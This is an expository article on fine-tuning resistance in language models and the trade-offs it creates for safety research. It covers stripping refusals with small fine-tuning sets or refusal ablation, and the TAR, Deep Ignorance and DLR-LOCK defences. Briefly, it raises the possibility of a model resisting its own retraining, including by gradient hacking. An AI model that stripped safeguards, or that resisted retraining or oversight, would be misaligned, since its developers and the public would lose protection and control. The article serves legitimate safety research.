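# Fine-tuning resistance as an obstacle to AI safety research and worst-case evaluation

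## Fine-tuning, resistance to it, and why researchers fine-tune models

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on new data. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a task such as legal drafting or medical note-taking, and other people use it to remove a model's safeguards. A model has fine-tuning resistance if it keeps a safeguard or a trait despite such training. Developers who release models to the public have good reason to want this resistance, but safety researchers have reason to be wary of it because they also fine-tune models. They do so to find out how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands, to bring out abilities that it does not readily show, and to build flawed models for study.

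*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, raises both concerns. It sets a key goal of making open models more "tamper resistant" against harmful fine-tuning. It also counts ease of study among the benefits of open models, and says that a worst-case risk assessment of such a model must analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Evaluators have to do that fine-tuning themselves, and tamper resistance makes it harder.

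### Weights, training and access

A large language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can apply post-training methods again after the model is released.

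Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples, each a prompt paired with the answer the trainer wants. Software computes the probability the model assigns to that answer, then shifts the weights slightly to raise it. Let θ be the model's weights and L(θ) the loss, a number that falls as the wanted answers become more likely. In its simplest form, a training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Researchers often state how much tampering a safeguard withstands as a number of these steps.

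In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of imitating examples. A grader scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check if the task has a verifiable result, as in mathematics or code.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. If a layer has a d × k weight matrix W, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where BA is the adapter, B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with r = 8 contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on model safeguards, names LoRA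 among the techniques that have made tampering more accessible. LoRA has also made research more accessible to people with small budgets.

Who can fine-tune a model, and how, depends on who holds its weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. An open-source release would normally include the training code and data as well. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result without handing over the weights. Researchers usually want white-box access, which means they can inspect a model's weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a prompt),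 usually with permission to fine-tune.

### Safeguards and character

A base model may have learned a lot about pathogens or explosives. Post-training can teach it to decline questions on these subjects, but this does not erase the knowledge. Someone can therefore remove the refusals by running ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The training only has to make the opening words of an answer more probable than those of a refusal, which is a much smaller change than teaching the model biology. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used just 51 such pairs. The toolkit also offers refusal ablation, which suppresses the activations associated with refusing. Because such edits also defeat safeguards, researchers often use the wider term "tamper resistance", which covers changes to weights or activations by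 any method.

Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals in the process. For example, when a hospital fine-tunes a model on clinical notes, the loss measures how well the model fits the notes and doesn't reward it for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Refusals can therefore erode without anyone noticing.

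Post-training also gives a model a character, meaning the values and dispositions it shows across many kinds of conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. *Open Character Training* (2025) treats an assistant's persona as a training target in its own right. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a pretrained model as able to simulate many personas, and alignment training as selecting a helpful and harmless Assistant as the default.

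If that account is right, later training can change the selection even if the new data doesn't mention values. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats character as a hidden variable that fine-tuning in one domain can shift, changing the model's answers on quite different subjects. For example, a model trained to flatter people about their health plans might also flatter them about their cars.

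A developer who wants something to survive fine-tuning could mean the model's safeguards against misuse or its character. Safeguards limit what a user can get out of the model, and include refusals and the absence of hazardous knowledge. Character governs how the model behaves, for instance whether it tells the truth when a lie would please the user. A model can have one without the other. For example, it could honestly answer every question about nerve agents, or it could refuse them all while deceiving its users about everything else.

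Nearly all measurements of fine-tuning resistance concern safeguards. The main score in *TAMPERBENCH* rates, from 0 to 1, how compliant, specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. Dombrowski and colleagues measure accuracy on questions about hazardous biology, compliance with dangerous requests, and the general quality of the text. None of these scores would change if a model became vain or dishonest but still refused harmful requests.

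Existing work on character mostly does not test resistance to fine-tuning. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) measures traits such as evil and sycophancy after fine-tuning, but its defences operate during the fine-tuning run, so they protect a model only if whoever trains it chooses to apply them. *Open Character Training* checks whether a model returns to its trained persona after a first reply written by an earlier version of the model without that persona. This tests the persona's depth but not its resistance to further training. Claims about how a model with hardened character would respond to a researcher's fine-tuning are therefore inferences, mainly from experiments on refusals and hazardous knowledge.

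### Where resistance comes from

The demand for resistance to fine-tuning is strongest for models with open weights. A company that hosts its own model can add filters, monitor for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once users have downloaded the weights, they can turn the filters off, and nobody can recall the copies. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the model itself. Developers of closed models have a weaker version of the same motive, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters and monitoring.

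Resistance is also a matter of degree. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can realistically aim only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Here, a "lock" is any measure with this aim, and a "hardened" model is one to which a developer has applied a lock. The amount of effort a lock adds to fine-tuning matters to both attackers and researchers.

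One of at least four ways to make a model more resistant to fine-tuning is to train it in anticipation of tampering. For example, the developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning steps during safety training and reward weights from which the attack makes little progress. This protection is part of the weights, so copies of the weights have it too. A version without the protection may well exist, because the developer can save a checkpoint (a stored copy of the weights) just before adding it.

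A developer can also keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes this approach by filtering dual-use content out of the pretraining data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which is more work than getting it to stop refusing. Researchers also have no earlier checkpoint that contains the missing knowledge, so an unfiltered counterpart exists only if somebody trains one separately. The approach has no clear equivalent for character traits. A developer can list documents about virology and leave them out, but it is hard to say which documents to remove to make a model incapable of flattery. Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish filtering out whole scientific domains, which looks promising as a durable safeguard, from filtering for simpler propensities such as toxicity, which does not.

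The architecture itself could make fine-tuning difficult. In principle, a designer could build a network that runs normally but has unstable or uninformative gradients, so that each useful training step takes far more computation. This might also hinder harmless fine-tuning, such as teaching the model Welsh, whereas training that anticipates harmful fine-tuning can at least try to leave harmless fine-tuning alone. Split deployment is a related approach in which the developer keeps some layers on its own servers and gives users the rest, so users cannot directly retrain the layers they do not have.

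Finally, a provider that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the uploaded examples and reject some of them, or stop offering the service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example of a model that customers could fine-tune this way. Since then, OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI lists the change among ordinary product retirements and gives no safety reason, but outside researchers who relied on the service still lose access. This kind of restriction is the easiest to lift for selected people, because it is set by the provider's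 rules and does not change the model's weights.

A fifth possibility is that a model might itself act to resist retraining, for instance by behaving during training in whatever way keeps its existing dispositions intact. Unlike the other four, this involves no lock that anyone designed. A developer could produce such a model by accident and might not know it.

### What researchers need fine-tuning for

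Several lines of safety research rely on changing a model's weights. In worst-case evaluations, testers fine-tune a model towards harm to find out what it could do after a capable adversary had modified it. In elicitation, which covers any technique for bringing out a model's full capability, researchers use fine-tuning to check whether a model that fails a test is unable to pass it or has the ability but doesn't use it. Researchers build model organisms by deliberately giving a model a flaw, such as a hidden goal, in order to study it. In interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, comparing the network before and after fine-tuning can show where a behaviour resides. Auditors check a developer's claims about a model, and some of their tests require white-box access.

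Locks affect these activities differently. A worst-case evaluation uses the same procedure that a misuse lock is meant to stop, with the same kind of data and the same update rule. It differs from an attack only in purpose, which has no effect on the gradient. Someone building a model organism may never work with hazardous knowledge and could be unaffected by a lock on refusals, but a lock on character would directly obstruct training a model to deceive.

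Developers already have a partial answer in the helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. They keep such versions because refusals spoil capability tests. Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on hazardous questions multiplied by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. An imaginary model that knows 80% of the answers but complies with only 5% of requests would score 0.04. If its refusals were removed so that it complied with 95%, it would score 0.76 without having learned anything new. They call this difference the safety gap. A tester who saw only the lower score would badly underestimate what a thief or a determined user could extract from the model.

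Anthropic says it used a helpful-only snapshot in part of its chemical and biological testing of Mythos 5.1 because refusals tended to lower scores in expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw dangerous help from the model) and several automated tests. Mythos 5.1 already had looser safeguards than the general release, Fable 5.1, but the two have identical weights, so loosening the outer filters does not remove refusals learned in training. Even the helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also engages outside evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Researchers who cannot get a helpful-only model from a developer have to make their own from open weights, by fine-tuning or refusal ablation, so making refusals hard to remove would affect them first.

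A helpful-only model would be less useful when a model's character is what resists fine-tuning. It lacks refusals, but it may have had much of the same training in tone, values and self-description as the public version. A copy saved before character training began would be more useful to a researcher who wants to replace those traits, but a developer that keeps helpful-only models for capability testing may not keep one.

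## Three views on what resistance would cost safety research

Safety researchers fine-tune models, and fine-tuning resistance makes this harder. People disagree about how much their work would suffer, and this section distinguishes three views. The obstruction view is that resistance blocks the tools researchers use to check whether models are safe, and burdens honest testers more than patient attackers. The acceptable-loss view is that research would lose little, or would lose something worth giving up, because nobody can undo the misuse of open weights. The exemption view is that developers should release the resistant model to the public and give researchers a version without the resistance. These labels are not standard, and several authors hold parts of more than one view.

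### The obstruction view

The case against locks runs roughly as follows:

1. Some dangerous capabilities come to light only when a tester changes a model's weights or activations.
2. A lock makes such changes more expensive for everyone, whatever their purpose.
3. Testers have to run more experiments than an attacker does, often with less time and money.
4. Locks will therefore leave testers with too low an estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

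The idea that testers need to change the model has good support. Casper (2025) draws on the literature in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* to argue that tampering gives better access to harmful capabilities than prompting does. Braun, Jang and colleagues, who study models trained to resist reinforcement learning, warn that prompting can easily miss latent capabilities and is wholly insufficient if users will be able to fine-tune the model. They say this is why developers are turning to reinforcement learning for worst-case evaluations.

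In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) present DLR-LOCK, a method from Apple that rebuilds parts of a model so that running it takes slightly more computing resources but training it takes far more. They accept that fine-tuning on any subject will take more resources, even for people with harmless purposes. A lock that affected only training on harmful data would still hinder worst-case evaluations, because they use that data.

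The claim that resistance hinders testers more than attackers is more contestable, but Sakamoto and colleagues' definition of a lock gives it some support. Let C(f → p) be the GPU-hours needed to train an original model f to performance p on some task, and C(g → p) the GPU-hours needed for its locked counterpart g. A lock with factor κ ensures that C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p). Both totals include failed runs made while looking for good training settings. An attacker can stop searching at the first success, but a tester who has found nothing must keep going to show that there is nothing to find. In an experiment on a small model, the lock required at least 6.4 times as much computation for the same result. If prices rise in proportion, 100 test runs at $50 each would go from $5,000 to $32,000. A university group might have to drop the project at that price, though a large company would barely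 notice the difference.

Sakamoto and colleagues also consider the case in which one attacker recovers an unlocked model and shares it, so that the others don't have to repeat the work. They reply that recovery takes about as much training as locking the model did, and that doing it efficiently requires training data that only the developer holds. Researchers could in principle use a shared copy too, but it would appear only after release, too late for tests that inform the release decision. All of this is inferred from how testing and attacking differ, since the experiments measured the amount of training required and did not compare testers with attackers.

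A less obvious drawback of resistance follows from an argument in the forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* The post considers a tester who fine-tunes a model on questions and correct answers to bring out everything it knows. This method would fail if the model could choose its outputs during training so that the weight updates left its hidden abilities hidden, which the post calls gradient hacking. The post argues that current models probably can't do this, because developers who train for tamper resistance have far more control than a model has, since they choose the data and the optimiser, yet their resistance disappears within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. If developers learned to build resistance that lasted, the argument would lose much of its force, since their success would show that weights that resist fine-tuning exist and that training can find them. The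 post does not draw this conclusion, but it does mention that resistance methods could help researchers build model organisms of models that interfere with their own training.

Few authors state the obstruction view outright as an objection to locks. Casper and colleagues come close when they complain that some major open-weight developers put legal language or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety evaluation, but they do not list tamper resistance among the obstacles. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to weights without offering a governed alternative pushes activity out of settings that outsiders can partly audit and into ones with minimal oversight. If the same were true of locks, researchers would move to older or unprotected models, and the hardened ones would be the least studied. That extension, like much of the case above, rests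 on work about evaluators' need for access to weights, and most of that work is not about locks.

### The acceptable-cost view

Most people who build fine-tuning resistance hold this view, though they tend to assume it more than argue for it. They start from the fact that nobody can recall released weights. *Deep Ignorance* opens with a quotation to that effect, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls managing open-weight misuse a shared international interest partly because the risks spread irreversibly. Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

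Ordinary safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs. Customers have also removed protections through a closed model's fine-tuning API, but the paper notes that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

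Fine-tuning resistance can help prevent misuse even if it can be broken. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), an early statement of the case for building resistant models, aims to make safety measures difficult to undo even for someone who has the parameters. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker with a limited budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because those attackers could train an unprotected model of their own. They also give developers a legal reason to use such safeguards. Tort law requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, so a developer who releases a model that criminals can easily adapt may be liable.

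The argument so far shows only that locks have benefits. Their makers also argue that research loses little, because a lock leaves most uses of a model unrestricted. Sakamoto and colleagues list four things that open weights allow: moving a model between platforms, inspecting and auditing it, reusing it as a checkpoint, and fine-tuning it. They say DLR-LOCK "constrains only the last". Researchers could still read every weight, run any prompt and record the activations.

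This is true of much research, but it understates the problem for auditing. Some audits involve fine-tuning, and some kinds of inspection use gradients, which require the same backward pass through the network that DLR-LOCK deliberately slows down. According to the DLR-LOCK paper, attackers who compute gradients face a disproportionate and unavoidable slowdown, and auditors who compute them would face it too. The slowdown may be tolerable for an audit that needs only a few gradients, whereas a training run needs thousands.

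A better argument for locks is that developers might not release some models' weights without them. The obstruction view compares a hardened open-weight model with an unprotected one. But if a developer considers the unprotected model too dangerous to release, the alternative is a closed model, whose weights outside researchers cannot inspect. Tamirisa and colleagues count academic safety research among the benefits of open weights, and they present their method as a way to make release safe. Casper and colleagues similarly think that better safeguards would help people keep the benefits of open models by avoiding a backlash. On this view, a lock could give researchers more access than they would otherwise have, but only if it leads the developer to release the model. If the developer would have released the weights anyway, the lock makes research harder and gives researchers nothing in return.

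Hardly any of this literature explicitly weighs the harm to research. The impact statement of *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) mentions help with economic and safety risks and states that no immediate harm to society is expected beyond what is usual for large models, but it does not mention safety researchers. Outside pressure on companies can be similarly one-sided. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records which developers released weights with "No tamper-resistant safeguards", including the makers of GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.

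The argument from misuse also does not justify every lock on a model. The *Lock-LLM Workshop* at NeurIPS 2025 brought together work on models that people cannot fine-tune, distil, compress or edit, presented as a way to prevent "unauthorized" use. An independent researcher without the developer's permission is unauthorised in that sense, however harmless the research. In *Self-Destructing Models*, the model's creator decides which uses count as harmful, based on their own values. A developer could therefore block experiments that might embarrass it, as well as pandemic research.

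The argument also doesn't carry over easily to character. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs a model that has the knowledge and no longer refuses, and has little reason to care whether it is otherwise honest or kind. A character lock would guard against different harms, such as a fraudster training a friendly assistant to deceive its users, or a business accidentally making its model sycophantic. Those harms matter, but they are less catastrophic than a pandemic, and a character lock would directly hinder researchers who build deceptive models for study. The balance of benefits and drawbacks could well be different for character, though this is an inference from work on safeguards.

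### The exemption view

The arguments so far assume that researchers have to work on the same model as everyone else, but a developer could release a locked model to the public and give researchers the unlocked version. Developers already do something similar when they give testers a helpful-only model. A developer that locks a finished model, for example with DLR-LOCK, still has the original to share, whereas one that filtered the pretraining data would have to train a second model on unfiltered data.

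Support for this view is scattered. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes tiers of access with proportionate limits on capability. Gomes thinks restrictions do less damage when paired with a governed alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud environment, because auditors can then see more of the activity. Casper and colleagues discuss gated access, in which a developer first gives a model to a small group, but they mean it as a step towards full release, which differs from a permanent exemption from a lock. The Singapore Consensus calls for secure access for independent third parties so that they can test models that might hide their abilities.

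Exemptions are the most attractive of the three views in theory, because there would be much less to trade off if they worked. But this view has two weaknesses that the others lack. First, an unlocked version is worth stealing, and one leak would permanently undo the public lock. Second, the unlocked version may differ from the public one. When Sakamoto and colleagues locked a small Qwen3 model, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.3% to 36.8% before anyone had tried to fine-tune it. A researcher who tested the original would be studying a slightly more knowledgeable model than the public one. An estimate of danger would then err on the side of caution, but a finding about a behavioural quirk might not transfer.

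### Authors who want both locks and tampering

Casper and colleagues call for both training methods that make models resist tampering and more evaluations that tamper with models. The experiments in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) use tampering to improve evaluations, and the paper's plans for future work include making models more robust to tampering.

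Building safeguards against tampering is compatible with trying to break them, because nobody can know that a safeguard works without attacking it. Tamirisa and colleagues used as many as 26 different attacks to test theirs. The two aims conflict only as safeguards improve, because each improvement makes the next evaluation harder. That conflict seems some way off. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025 and found no mention of training for tamper resistance. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests under tampering. Developers may do more than they document, but the dispute over how resistance would affect research has so far been mostly about models that do not yet exist.

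### The questions that divide the views

How much fine-tuning resistance would hinder safety research depends largely on how strong the defences are. Their developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues say the best result confirmed by outside testers is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse such techniques. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested several ways of removing a capability from a finished model and found none that was both selective and durable. In one set of experiments, eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Resistance is also hard to measure, and Hossain and colleagues note that unreliable tests have already led to conclusions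 that others overturned.

Weak locks undermine both the obstruction view and the acceptable-cost view, because a lock that can be removed by fine-tuning on eight examples neither hinders researchers nor stops attackers. The acceptable-cost view is strongest when locks are moderately strong, which would deter casual misusers but not a well-funded evaluator. Even then, a small academic group may have a budget closer to the casual misuser's.

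People also disagree about whether a worst-case test must defeat the model's resistance to fine-tuning. A tester who wants to learn what an attacker could do with the released model has to attack that model with resources like the attacker's, and the resistance makes this harder. A version without the resistance is enough for learning how dangerous the model would be if the resistance failed. A cautious developer might prefer this second test, because a new attack could break the resistance after release, when the weights can no longer be withdrawn.

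How much resistance would hinder safety research also depends on whether other methods can replace fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Testers could do the same, so resistance would hinder their work less, but it would also provide less protection. These substitutes are likely to suit some work better than others. Steering a model's activations might reveal a hidden ability, but a researcher studying how training produces deception has to train a model.

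Finally, the exemption view depends on whether exemptions work. Someone has to decide who qualifies, keep the non-resistant copies from leaking, and show that results from them apply to the resistant model. And if developers grant exemptions only to a few evaluators under contract, every other researcher still has to work with the resistant model.

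## How resistance is built and how much tampering it survives

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make models resist fine-tuning, and three show the main approaches. TAR (2024) trains a finished model against simulated attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters hazardous material out of the training data from the start. DLR-LOCK (2026) rebuilds the network so that training it takes far more memory and time. Outside testers have broken TAR and most defences like it, whereas the evidence for data filtering and DLR-LOCK comes mainly from their developers.

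### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is the method of Tamirisa and colleagues. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by disrupting its answers about hazardous biology. This safeguard does not have to withstand fine-tuning. TAR then adds resistance with two nested loops:

1. The inner loop simulates an attack. It takes the current weights and fine-tunes them on harmful data for 64 steps.
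2. The outer loop measures how much harmful ability came back. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a varied set of attacks. The loss L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe. The loss L_retain is low if the model, before any attack, still predicts ordinary text well and processes it much as it used to. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

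Each pass through the outer loop replaces θ with θ − η(λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain), where g_TR and g_retain are the gradients of the two losses. Computing exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of 64 further training steps may not be feasible, so TAR computes g_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack always shifted the weights by the same amount.

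The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues got the best results by rewarding high entropy, where the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next words. This eventually held back the simulated attack from start to finish. They also tried the more obvious option of rewarding the model when the attacker's loss is high, but that loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell, so an attacker who trained for slightly longer would have succeeded.

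Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity, the undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. No rival defence kept the average below 61%. But the model's score on unrelated general knowledge also fell, from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR's protection also varied against LoRA-style attacks and against some learning rates outside the range used in the simulations, which is a serious weakness because real attackers choose their own settings.

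### *Deep Ignorance*: filtering the training data

TAR is meant to suppress knowledge that the model already has. *Deep Ignorance* describes a two-stage filter to keep the model from acquiring it. The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A text search then flagged any training document containing at least two of these terms, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier processed the flagged documents and removed those it classified as likely to contain the unwanted material. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

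The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data, then attacked them by fine-tuning on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is more than ten times what the researchers found for defences added after training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

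The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or about $100 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per processor-hour. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and suggests that good data may be the real bottleneck, since producing the proxy datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

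Other studies of filtering report very different figures, partly because they measure different things. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a strictly filtered model regained the missing knowledge after 350 training steps, while a model that had gone through unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) needed only 50. But each step used about 260,000 tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, compared with roughly 30,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, so the 350 steps used as many of these tokens as about 3,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

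*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) set an easier target for the attacker. It measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens. This shows that filtering can look strong or weak depending on the test. It does not refute the larger figures, because predicting the prose of a medical paper may be much easier than answering an expert's questions.

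Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by adding, after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size and was only threefold in their smallest model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly found that filtering becomes more effective as developers use more computation for pretraining. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the billion-weight model.

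An attacker who has the withheld data can undo the protection. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers filtered information about viruses out of a protein model's training data, then trained the model on the withheld data. They found no measurable difference between the recovered model and one that had seen all the data from the start. This suggests that a developer could help a trusted researcher by handing over the missing data instead of a second model, though the result may not hold for chatbots.

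### DLR-LOCK: making training expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues wanted fine-tuning resistance that would hold even against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. That rules out some tricks. For example, a developer could multiply all the weights in one layer by 100 and divide those in the layer before it by 100. In a simple network the two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but ordinary fine-tuning becomes slow or unstable. However, anyone who looks at the weights can see the imbalance and reverse it.

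DLR-LOCK relies instead on the extra memory that training a network takes compared with running it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. During training, it has to keep them or compute them again, because it needs them to calculate the gradient. If a developer rearranges the same number of weights into many thin layers, running the model takes about the same amount of arithmetic, but training it takes much more memory.

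Most language models contain wide components called MLPs, which process each token separately. DLR-LOCK replaces each MLP with a chain of about 140 thin layers, each of which computes

h_next = h + α · U σ(V · norm(h))

Here h is a list of d numbers representing a token. The layer rescales the list (norm), V compresses it to r numbers, σ applies a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to d numbers. The layer then multiplies this output by a learned number α and adds it to h. In the smallest model, d is 1,024 and r is 32, so U and V together have only 65,536 weights, and the whole chain is about as large as the MLP it replaces. But training must store about 3d numbers per token at every layer, or roughly 430,000 per token for the whole chain. The memory these components need grows in proportion to d/r, which is 32 here.

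To build the lock, the developer first trains each chain separately to reproduce the outputs of the MLP it will replace. The developer then trains all the chains together until the locked model's predictions match the original's.

An attacker can save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, but this raises the arithmetic per token by about a third. LoRA does not bypass the lock either, because the gradient still has to pass back through every thin layer. When Sakamoto and colleagues tried LoRA without recomputation on their smallest locked model, training ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

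The lock has drawbacks for ordinary users. With specially written software, the deepest version of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process 32,768-token inputs, and 2.35 times as long with 1,024-token inputs. More worryingly, its MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 58.1%, a drop few developers would accept in a flagship model. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this to a limited training budget and a mismatch between their data and the data behind Qwen3. Models they pretrained themselves lost much less on other tests but scored close to chance on MMLU, so those results can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

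How much more data and time it takes to fine-tune a locked model depends on the task. The table gives the multiples for locked versions of the researchers' own models.

| Fine-tuning data | Data, 0.6B model | Data, 8B model | Time, 0.6B model | Time, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 2.5× | 2.4× | 62× | 40× |
| Harmful answers | 3.2× | 1.9× | 39× | 17× |
| Computer code | 1.5× | 1.6× | 40× | 27× |
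| Sentiment labels | 1.0× | 0.9× | 29× | 15× |

The times come from unoptimised software, so a skilled attacker could probably work faster. For harmful answers, the times compare each model at its own best result, and the locked model's best was slightly worse. Sakamoto and colleagues measured how well the models predicted harmful answers, but did not check whether the models' own answers became more harmful.

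Teaching a locked model to label sentences as positive or negative took no more data than usual. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the model already computes most of what this task requires, so fine-tuning has little to change. When they replaced each MLP with a single layer instead of a chain of 142, the best result an attacker could reach was just as poor, which suggests that depth slows fine-tuning but does not worsen its results. No outside team appears to have published an attack on DLR-LOCK.

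### What independent testers found

In their review, Casper and colleagues report that defences survive at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests, and many fail within dozens. Those that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. These findings cover methods applied after a model has learned the material, not pretraining filters. Casper and Kyle O'Brien are lead authors on both the review and *Deep Ignorance*, so their more favourable view of filtering is not independent.

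TAR fits the pattern. According to *Deep Ignorance*, two outside evaluations found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

In the broadest test so far, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, most of them without special defences, using nine kinds of tampering. Some attacks used harmful data, and others used harmless data that might weaken refusals by accident. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that readily agreed to harmful requests but were too incompetent to help. One version of Qwen3 fell from 59% to 18% on the ability test.

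All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Among five models with published defences, TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 0.18 on the ability test before any attack, compared with 0.45 without TAR. That loss of ability weakens the case for the defence. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave no sign that larger models resist tampering better.

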